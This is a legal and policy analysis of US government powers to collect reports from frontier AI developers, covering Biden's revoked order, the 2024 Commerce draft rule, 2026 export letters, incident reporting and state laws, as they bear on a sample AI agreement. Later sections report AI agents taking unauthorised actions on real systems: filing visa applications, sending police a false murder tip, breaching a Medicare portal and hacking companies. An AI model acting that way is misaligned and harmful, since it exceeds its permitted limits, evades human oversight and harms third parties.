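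Only part of the untested legal dispute matters for the sample agreement. The agreement requires information about clusters and large training runs, and even a sceptical judge might have allowed Commerce to compile a list of clusters. It does not require red-team results or descriptions of security measures, which were the hardest to defend as facts about industrial capacity.

In her proposals for a lawful order, Mehra argued that courts would defer more to a president who demanded disclosures to counter foreign adversaries, because presidents have constitutional power of their own in foreign affairs. A president carrying out an arms control agreement could claim the same deference. But Mehra would still require the order to have a nexus with the supply of goods and services for defence, and a promise to inform a rival does not obviously have one.

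The lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence of what a reluctant company would do. Leading developers had agreed to some voluntary disclosures before Biden signed the order, so the government was asking the most cooperative part of the industry for information it had partly promised to share. A treaty partner would care more about a company that wanted to hide a training run.

### The revocation

President Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the order, and he did so on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The survey was then six days short of a year old.

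The revocation immediately ended the instruction to Commerce, along with the definitions and interim thresholds that determined who had to report. Companies that had answered the survey appear to have had no further report due on a fixed date, because quarterly reporting was only a proposed rule.

The survey's status was less clear. Commerce had issued it using powers over industrial surveys that President Obama delegated to the department in a 2012 order, which Trump did not revoke. In principle, Commerce could still have required companies to finish answering. But on 23 January, in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI dominance, and to grant companies any available exemptions in the meantime. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth,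 in the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), found it unclear which actions should stop or had already stopped.

Trump gave Commerce no instructions in either order about the reports that companies had already filed. Section 705(d) made the reports confidential, and the revocation could not affect that section, so an official who wilfully leaked one would still have been committing a crime. What Commerce has since done with the reports is not publicly known.

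The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, and Trump's order preserved "the authority granted by law" to each department. In June 2025 the GAO (2025), the federal audit office, told a House subcommittee that Titles I, III and VII of the Act were in effect. If the original survey was lawful, Commerce could therefore lawfully have sent the same companies the same questions on 21 January 2025, although the president no longer directed it to.

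The same was true of another part of Biden's order, which told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. That part relied on a separate statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. Trump revoked the instruction to Commerce (White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025)), but its legal basis survived, and he told Congress in March 2025 that the emergency was still in effect.

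### What a treaty partner would have seen

If the sample agreement had been in force from the start of 2024 and Washington had drawn its declarations from the survey, the other state might have received two declarations before Trump took office. When the third fell due in mid-2025, Commerce would have had an aging list of clusters and training plans and no instruction to collect new answers.

The United States would still have owed the declaration under international law. It could have asked companies to volunteer the figures, which would have left gaps, or it could have missed the deadline. Trump would not have had to withdraw from the agreement or give the notice that withdrawal usually requires. He would not have had to mention the agreement either, because the 2023 order that supplied the data was one line in a list of revocations that also covered ethnic advisory councils and Alaskan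 oil leases.

The partner would then have had to work out whether the data was missing because the US government had stopped asking companies about their training runs or because it had decided to hide them, which would be hard to tell from abroad. Satellites could have helped the partner monitor the largest clusters, but not what companies were running on them.

A president might be more reluctant to revoke an order that served an international agreement. Biden's order protected no foreign government's interests, so revoking it did the United States no harm abroad, whereas ending treaty reports would give the other state grounds to stop its own. This would restrain only a president who valued the other state's data. If Biden's order had served a treaty, Trump's campaign promise to repeal it would have given the partner some warning of when the reports would probably stop, but the partner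 would have had no legal means in the United States to keep them coming. A cautious negotiator would therefore ask, before signing, for the reporting duty to rest on a legal basis that a new president could not cancel on the first day.

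## The Commerce Department's 2024 proposed reporting rule

On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule that would have replaced January's one-time survey with a duty to report every quarter. A final rule would have been harder for a new president to undo than President Biden's order, but Commerce never issued one.

The bureau planned to add the duty to Part 702, its existing survey regulations, which require a company to report only when Commerce sends it a survey. The proposed rule would have required companies to report without being asked. This would suit a treaty much better, because Commerce can't survey a company it doesn't know about.

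### Who would have had to report

The reporting duty would have applied to any "covered U.S. person". The Federal Register notice defines the term to cover American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. The duty would therefore have applied to universities and non-profits as well as companies.

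A covered person would have had to report conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The training trigger applied to any AI model, so a developer could not have avoided reporting by arguing that its model was harmless.

The rule covered American persons, but the sample agreement covers American territory. If a foreign company had rented chips in Virginia for a large training run, it would have had no duty to report the run, and neither would the cloud company, since it was not conducting the run. Biden had meant to deal with foreign customers through the separate cloud rules that he told Commerce to propose.

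Biden's order covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, but the proposed text refers to "coming into possession" of one, so a company that had owned its cluster for years could have argued that it had nothing to report. The bureau explained that companies which "have developed" large clusters would have to file, but in a dispute the text of a regulation normally counts for more than the agency's explanation of it.

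### The quarterly procedure

Notices would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each would have listed the activities planned for the next six months, so the April notice would have covered the period to 15 October. Because the periods overlap, a developer that planned well ahead would have reported the same training run at least twice before starting it, and the Commerce Department could have seen any change between notices.

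The notice itself was only an email identifying the activity. The detail would have come in a second stage:

1. Commerce sends the company questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer all of them.
2. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, Commerce says so and the company has 14 days to resubmit. This repeats until the filing is complete.
3. If Commerce needs the answers clarified, the company has seven days to respond, though it can ask for longer.

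If a company had filed on 15 April, needed one correction and one clarification, and received same-day replies from Commerce, its file would have been complete by 5 June, well within the sample agreement's six-month cycle. But the proposed rule set no deadline for Commerce to send its questions, so delays at Commerce could have used up the remaining time.

A company that had reported once and then had no reportable activity would have had to file a statement saying so in each of the next seven quarters. After seven such statements in a row, it could have stopped filing until it had new activity to report. These statements would be useful to a treaty partner because a false statement is much harder to explain away than silence, which a company can blame on misunderstanding the rule. But the requirement would not have covered developers that had never filed a first notice.

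### What Commerce would have asked

The follow-up questions had to cover the subjects in section 4.2 of Biden's order (training, model weights and red-team tests) and other information about safety, reliability or national security risks.

All of these topics concern models. The bureau's introduction repeats the reporting duty that Biden's order placed on cluster owners, but the text of the regulation never mentions a cluster's location or total power. Commerce could still have asked about both, because the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. Officials would have decided what to ask a cluster owner that trained no models, and once Trump revoked the order, nothing in the draft would have required them to ask where the cluster was.

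Commerce would have kept the answers confidential under section 705(d), so it could have shared them with a joint commission only if the President made the finding that section requires.

### Thresholds and arithmetic

The bureau started from the interim thresholds in Biden's order and changed some of the details for clusters.

| | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
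| Run using mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Network between machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Site | Machines in a single data centre | No such condition |

The faster network requirement would have excluded some older clusters. Dropping the single-site condition would have brought in clusters spread over several buildings if fast enough data centre networking connected them. Owners could not then have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two neighbouring halls, but one reportable cluster might have had several addresses.

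A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second performs 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Training takes longer in practice because the threshold refers to a theoretical maximum that no developer reaches. At 40% of that maximum, the run would take 29 days.

The proposed rule's threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule excluded sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without it, an H100 runs at about 990 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) for the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training. Nvidia advertises 1,979 teraFLOPS, which assumes sparsity and would put the threshold at about 50,500 chips.

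An H100's speed also depends on the number format. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and its 8-bit speed without sparsity is 1,979 teraFLOPS. Some developers have trained models partly in 8-bit, and the proposed rule did not specify a format. A company with 60,000 H100s would have been over the threshold if it counted 8-bit operations and well under it if it counted 16-bit ones. The bureau did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A treaty would have to specify the number format too, or the two states could in good faith declare figures based on different formats.

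The cluster threshold was also high relative to the training threshold. An owner of 90,000 H100s would not have had to report them (counting their 16-bit performance), yet those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 13 days. The developer would still have had to report the training run. But a treaty partner would want to match each reported run to a reported cluster to find out where it took place, and some runs would have had none.

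The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) raised this problem. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better threshold, since a cluster of that speed would need roughly a quarter of a year for 10^26 operations (the exact figure is 116 days, nearer four months). That speed requires about 10,100 H100s, almost the same size as the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect, on the estimate Koopmanschap and Barten use. A rule with that threshold would have given a treaty partner a list of clusters that it could largely check by satellite.

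### What the sample agreement would still have lacked

For training runs, the proposed rule would have supplied nearly all the information needed under the sample agreement. It set the same threshold, required reports twice as often as the agreement does, and covered planned as well as completed runs.

The proposed rule did not make clear what counts as a single training run. The bureau defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including the fine-tuning that follows the main run, but it did not say whether to add the operations from each stage together. A developer that spent 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 4 × 10^25 on later training would have used 1.2 × 10^26 in total, which is above the 10^26 reporting threshold, but it could have claimed that neither run was reportable.

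The cluster reports would have contained much less information. The draft did not require owners to state where their clusters were, how many chips they had or of what type. Total computing power can't replace a chip count, because an inspector can count the chips in a hall but can't see how many operations per second they can perform. The Future of Life Institute wanted Commerce to create a registry of large clusters, down to the individual chips. It also wanted data centres to report the models and numbers of their chips, developers to name the hardware they used for each run, and chipmakers to report large sales. With those additions, the American list would have resembled the chip registries in most AI treaty proposals.

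The draft let Commerce return incomplete filings but provided no outside check on whether complete ones were true. Section 705 would still have let American officials inspect a site. The Future of Life Institute proposed gradually stricter verification of the registry, eventually using mechanisms built into the chips to confirm their location and use. It also proposed a confidential channel for employees to report risks independently of their employers. This channel would be cheap and would not depend on the company's honesty, but it would work only if employees used it.

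### Hours, companies and the industry's objections

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The low end was possible because the training threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. Developers have since passed that threshold of 10^26 operations, so a count today would be higher. The bureau expected to revise the thresholds as technology advanced, and noted that this might limit the number of companies covered. That is sensible for a domestic survey but awkward for a treaty, because raising the threshold to spare smaller companies would also remove training runs from US declarations.

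The bureau estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Three trade associations objected that this was too low. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) divided the total by 15 companies, got 333 hours each, and said the estimate "vastly underestimates" the effort. *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the software industry association SIIA, made the same calculation and reached the same conclusion. So did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), which listed the staff a company would have to involve, including those in computing infrastructure, model testing, sales forecasting and legal.

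The Chamber described 333 hours as the maximum per company, but it is the minimum. If only five companies had qualified, the same 5,000 hours would have averaged 1,000 each. The three associations' claim is plausible but hard to assess because none of them gave its own estimate. Companies would also have had less work under the sample agreement, which does not need the test results and security descriptions that probably account for much of the work.

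CCIA and SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber asked for one a year. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer follow-up questions. Reports every six months would match the sample agreement's schedule, but annual reports would leave every second declaration without new data. The order's critics mainly argued that the Defense Production Act did not allow Commerce to demand the reports, but none of the three associations made that argument. SIIA supported the order's aim of balancing safety with competitiveness.

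Their other complaints were practical. The Chamber asked whether a company would have to keep reporting the same cluster every quarter, and CCIA suggested letting companies submit a short statement that the cluster was still running. CCIA also wanted a list of activities that do not count as training. CCIA and SIIA both wanted a common method for counting operations and recommended one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

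SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber all raised security concerns. Commerce planned to collect the notices by email, and SIIA warned that if a company emailed an encrypted file and then the password, an intruder with access to the inbox could open the file. It recommended an online portal and isolated data storage. CCIA and the Chamber also wanted the reports exempted from freedom of information requests, and SIIA asked Commerce to clarify whether they would be. A file listing the locations of the largest US AI clusters and their owners' training plans would be a target for foreign spies with or without a treaty. The law firm Skadden (2024) saw a different risk for companies, that Commerce could use the data to design later export controls.

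### Are operations the right thing to count?

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that the rule's threshold, a number of operations, is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with less computing power may be more dangerous than a larger one. The centre, part of a technology policy think tank in Washington, agreed that the government should know more about the AI industry. But it preferred thresholds based on performance, which Commerce's own AI Safety Institute already favoured in its draft guidelines.

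The centre is right that the number of operations is a poor measure of danger, and the problem grows as developers learn to get more from each operation. Even the Future of Life Institute, which supported the rule, noted that models were becoming more capable while needing less computing power. For verification, though, counting operations has an advantage over measuring performance, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a run will use before it starts and can report a plan. Nobody knows how well a model will perform until it has been trained, and then the score depends on who runs the test and how hard they try. A treaty partner can also estimate a data centre's capacity from its size and power supply, but cannot estimate a test score from outside.

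The centre also objected on behalf of open-source projects, in which volunteers in several countries may build a model together and nobody clearly owns the weights. In 2024 few such projects came close to 10^26 operations, so the burden would have been mostly hypothetical.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, focused more on speed in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. It wanted Commerce to be able to request reports between the quarterly dates. Under the quarterly schedule, a company could have decided on a run on 16 April, finished it in twelve days and reported it only on 15 July, eleven weeks after it ended. The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week. IAPS also recommended criteria for passing safety-critical information from the bureau to other bodies, which comes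 closer than any of the other comments to what a treaty would need. But section 705(d) would have been an obstacle to passing that information to anyone outside the government.

### What became of the rule

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Skadden expected the bureau "to move quickly to implement" the rule. The bureau had not finalized it when President Trump took office 101 days later.

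Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not formally end the rulemaking. Commerce's spring 2025 agenda of regulations in progress still listed the rule under "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), published in September, almost eight months after the revocation. The same agenda included an entry for rescinding another Biden rule on AI, which limited exports of advanced chips, so the new officials had been through the list. They may have kept the reporting rule deliberately, or may not have got round to removing it.

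It is less clear whether the reporting rule is on the next agenda, the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*, which covers work expected between November 2025 and October 2026. A summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list the reporting rule among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules. This is weak evidence that the rule is absent from the agenda, because the firm covers only rules that affect trade and also left the reporting rule out of its 2025 summary, when the rule was certainly on the agenda.

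Commerce has not issued a final rule, and there is no public record that it withdrew the proposal, so the rule is best described as dormant. Whether it is dormant or withdrawn makes little practical difference, since no company has ever had to file a notice under it.

Finishing the rule in time might not have saved it either. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel regulations issued in the last months of the previous one if simple majorities in both chambers vote to do so and the president signs. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025. An agency cannot reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law, so a hurried final rule could have left Commerce with less power than it has now.

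A later administration could in principle finalize the draft. It cites the Defense Production Act and President Obama's 2012 order as well as Biden's, and it contains its own definitions, so Commerce could delete the reference to Biden's revoked order and still have a working rule for as long as the Act was in force. Companies would probably sue, arguing that comments from October 2024 were too old to support the rule. Adapting the draft to a treaty would be harder. Courts require a final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposed one, so that the public has had a fair chance to comment. A requirement to state a cluster's location might pass that test, because the bureau discussed it in 2024. Nobody had any reason then to comment on foreign inspectors or a joint commission, so Commerce would need a new proposal to include them.

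## Federal demands on AI developers in 2026: agreements, export controls and incident reports

The Trump administration revoked Biden's reporting duty and did not replace it. By the end of 2026 it was nevertheless testing AI models before release, had caused one developer to switch off two models worldwide, and was telling all AI companies to report security incidents. A foreign government would be only partly right to conclude that Washington can get what it wants from developers without a disclosure statute. Officials relied on a specific statute in only one of these cases, and legal commentators doubted that it applied.

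### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Most of the order concerns the government's own cyber defences, but section 3 deals with AI developers. The order gave three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

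The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers, under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. That limited release may come well before the public launch.

Trump cited only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as his authority. He did not need to name a statute, because the order imposes no duty on any company. He also denied, in section 3(c), that the section authorises any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That list does not include reporting, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce could therefore send AI companies a new section 705 survey without contradicting the order,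 as long as the Defense Production Act remained in force.

The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined covered models too narrowly. It also noted that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would attract attackers.

*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot judge how narrow its definition of a covered model is. Officials showed the final text to selected companies early that month but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. One person involved told Axios that the definition in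 effect assumes companies know when they are building a covered model.

The text was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. He also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it would conflict with any treaty that let foreign inspectors examine American models, and the other state's negotiators could not learn of the conflict from the public record.

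Even if every developer took part, the framework would supply little of what the sample agreement requires. Officials would learn what a nearly finished model can do, but not necessarily how many operations the developer used to train it or where the chips were. Cloud companies that own clusters but train no models would have nothing to submit. The framework does offer access to the model itself, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires but the sample agreement does not.

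Voluntary testing has produced real information. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that by July the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had agreements to examine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations with a staff of about 30. This is a better record than the 2024 survey's, though again all the companies had chosen to cooperate.

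### The "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and a group of technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the signatories OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of controls and audits.

Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Officials have also called it a memorandum of understanding, a term that governments normally use when they do not intend to create legal obligations. No statute supports the accord, and a signatory that stopped complying would break no law.

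The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to implement the accord. Its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry establish its own body to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force has no statutory authority.

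Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, though they own some of the country's largest computing clusters. A treaty declaration of clusters based on the accord would omit theirs unless the companies volunteered the figures separately.

Agreements have one legal advantage over section 705. A company can use one to consent in writing to the government passing its data to a named foreign body. Section 705(d) protects information mainly because the company has asked for confidentiality, so consenting in advance would remove much of the legal difficulty. The government could write that consent into an enforceable contract, for instance as a condition of buying the company's products. The September accord includes no such consent, and a company that owned clusters but sold nothing to the government would have little reason to sign.

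### The Commerce letter of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order denying any licensing power, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Within about 24 hours, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

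Anthropic decided it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days. Rasser, who set out this chronology, stressed that it remains unclear whether anyone independent had checked the findings. Anthropic said Lutnick had not given specific details of the security concern.

This time there was a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce control exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, which let it send a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has used such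 letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented.

The two provisions Lutnick cited were a poor fit for the restrictions in his letter. One was a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he restricted foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military uses he had in mind. The other was a provision of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

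### Does using a chatbot count as an export?

Commerce's authority over users inside the United States depends on the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Under this rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague has exported them to China.

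Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that the rule does not fit a hosted AI model. A user types a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The bureau had said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly, or having potential access to it, is not necessarily a release. It had also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

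Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. If foreign companies can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access starts to look like transferring the technology, and Anthropic has itself complained about Chinese laboratories distilling models. The Harvard Law Review essay countered with an analogy to ordinary software, where the regulations exclude object code, the version a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

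This argument is strong for customers but much weaker for employees. Someone who can copy the weights has the whole model, so giving a foreign employee that access is probably a release of technology, as the Harvard essay conceded in a footnote. This matters for verification because frontier developers employ many foreign nationals, some of whom work on unreleased models.

### What Commerce could learn from export controls

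Lutnick's letter restricted access to the models but did not require Anthropic to hand over information. Commerce does have the power to demand information under the Export Control Reform Act. The department can inspect and obtain books, records and other information from anyone subject to the Act, and it can issue subpoenas (50 U.S.C. 4820). Its regulations generally require exporters to keep transaction records for five years. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, compared with one year and $10,000 under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The Export Control Reform Act has no sunset clause.

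Commerce already collects some export data to share with other governments. The United States belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods and notify each other of certain transfers. American exporters must report some sensitive shipments to Commerce twice a year so that the government can make these notifications. The sample agreement needs a similar system with the same six-month cycle, but Wassenaar is a political commitment rather than a binding treaty, and it covers exports.

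The Act's confidentiality rule is also easier to reconcile with a treaty. Unlike section 705(d), it requires Commerce to withhold information only from "public disclosure", unless the secretary decides that release is in the national interest. That wording leaves more room to share information privately with a joint commission.

The main obstacle is that Congress gave Commerce these powers to enforce export controls. A cluster in Texas that an American company runs for American customers has no obvious connection with exports. A subpoena to learn the cluster's size would invite the objection that it serves another purpose, as would a section 705 survey conducted only to inform the treaty partner.

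If Commerce put model weights on the control list, developers would need licences for many of their own foreign staff, and the department could make regular reports on training runs a condition of each licence. This would cover even a company that kept its best model in-house, but not cloud companies that only rent out chips. A future administration could also remove the control quickly. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the Biden administration's 2025 rule on AI exports, which would have created a control category for weights.

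Export records would be more useful for checking the other state's declaration than for writing the American one, because licence applications and sales records show where American chips went. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that Commerce issued an interim final rule in November 2026 to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips. Unlike the June letter, that rule is public, so another government can read it and companies know in advance what it requires.

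### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought the first legal challenge to the June letter. The American legal software company, which has Canadian developers, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on it (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*). It also alleged that Anthropic had complied "under threat of enforcement consequences" (quoted in Hale, 2026, *'Way out of line'*).

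Legion mainly argues that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Its lawyers challenge other possible sources of authority as well as the export statute. For instance, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts "informational materials", and Legion argues that this exemption covers a model's answers. Legion also relies on the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court considered in February when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs.

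Legion has to argue so broadly partly because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute that normally governs judicial review of agencies. A company therefore has to show that Commerce went beyond the law altogether or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it acted arbitrarily or skipped a comment period.

No court is known to have ruled on the suit by early December 2026. Fable 5 came back a week after Legion filed, so the government can argue there is nothing left to decide. Legion can answer that Commerce could send the same letter again. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the legality of the June letter will remain unsettled, as the legality of the 2024 survey did.

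The letter worked very quickly. Commerce did not have to publish a rule or wait for comments, and Anthropic complied without a court order. In February, Defense Secretary Hegseth had threatened the same company with Title I of the Defense Production Act but did not get his terms by the deadline. The legal form of the June demand may therefore have contributed to Anthropic's compliance, as the penalties for breaking export law certainly did.

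A treaty partner would find the method less attractive. Commerce singled out one developer, gave few reasons and kept its letter private, though Bloomberg published it four days later. Officials can compel one company in a day while leaving its competitors alone, and the partner would not know which companies had received letters. Rasser wants Congress to replace such letters with a review agency that would issue written findings and time-limited orders. That would help a company more than a foreign government, since the agency would review models' security rather than count computing clusters.

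### "Not optional"

The Super Intelligence Force made the broadest demand of 2026 and gave the least legal support for it. In late September, Anthropic had discovered that its models had taken unauthorised actions on real websites during testing. One had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, and another had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The task force's leaders responded on 9 October with a statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

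The leaders wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. They said the process was "not optional" and called it a "critical national security obligation". But they cited no statute, regulation or executive order, only the task force itself and the memorandum that companies had signed ten days earlier. They did not define an incident or name a penalty. The demand applied to all AI companies, including those that had not signed the memorandum.

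A company that ignored the statement would therefore have broken no rule that the task force identified, but it might still have faced consequences. Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary who helps lead the task force, has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Developers had reason to take that threat seriously after June.

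Knowingly giving the government false information on a material point is a federal crime, even when the report is voluntary. This protects officials against invented figures, but it does not help them when a company chooses not to report.

### From a demand to a reporting system

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, adopted a charter and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It put Michael in charge of building a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to the White House, members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

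A day later the NSA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A control near-miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable risk of one.

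The agencies also want developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. A verifier could use such logs for other purposes, since a reliable record of what ran on a cluster is hard to produce afterwards. But the practices are voluntary, and the agencies created channels for sharing reports with them, not with other governments.

Hoefer pointed out that the more candid an incident report is, the more useful it becomes to anyone suing the company. A good report records when engineers knew about the incident and which safeguards failed. The administration had increased this legal risk by embracing liability as a way to enforce AI safety, as Eastland (2026) reported in mid-October in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

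By mid-November, five weeks after the leaders had declared reporting compulsory, the task force was offering companies an incentive to report voluntarily. It advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news summary by the software company Emergent. Officials thought the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be discouraging companies from sharing information.

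The relief covers only part of the risk. A federal agency can choose not to bring a case, but the task force cannot stop a state attorney general or an injured customer from suing. Congress could do that by statute. For example, it has long kept accident investigators' reports out of aviation damages suits. Without similar protection, a company's lawyers would still have good reason to keep a report short.

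Two cases in 2026 suggest that the government cannot count on prompt voluntary reporting. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and sent the report to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Fischer and Presta, who described both cases on 30 November, concluded that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* noted that the public had learned of recent incidents only through outside researchers and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers.

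Delays like these would weaken the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to open in September. If an American developer's model broke into a Chinese system, American officials might first hear of it from Chinese officials.

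## State transparency laws in California and New York

State legislatures have required AI developers to report to the government on a schedule, but Congress never has. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law has a sunset clause, and no president can revoke them.

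New York's law started out stricter. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a rewrite and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explained that the rewrite brought the act closer to California's law. Long passages of the two laws are now identical.

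### Who has to report

Both laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The sample agreement uses the same threshold, as did the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule. The state laws are clearer than the Commerce draft about how to count operations. SB 53 requires a developer to add the operations used for fine-tuning and other later changes to those of the original run (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). The Commerce draft might have allowed developers to stay under the threshold by treating each stage as a separate run.

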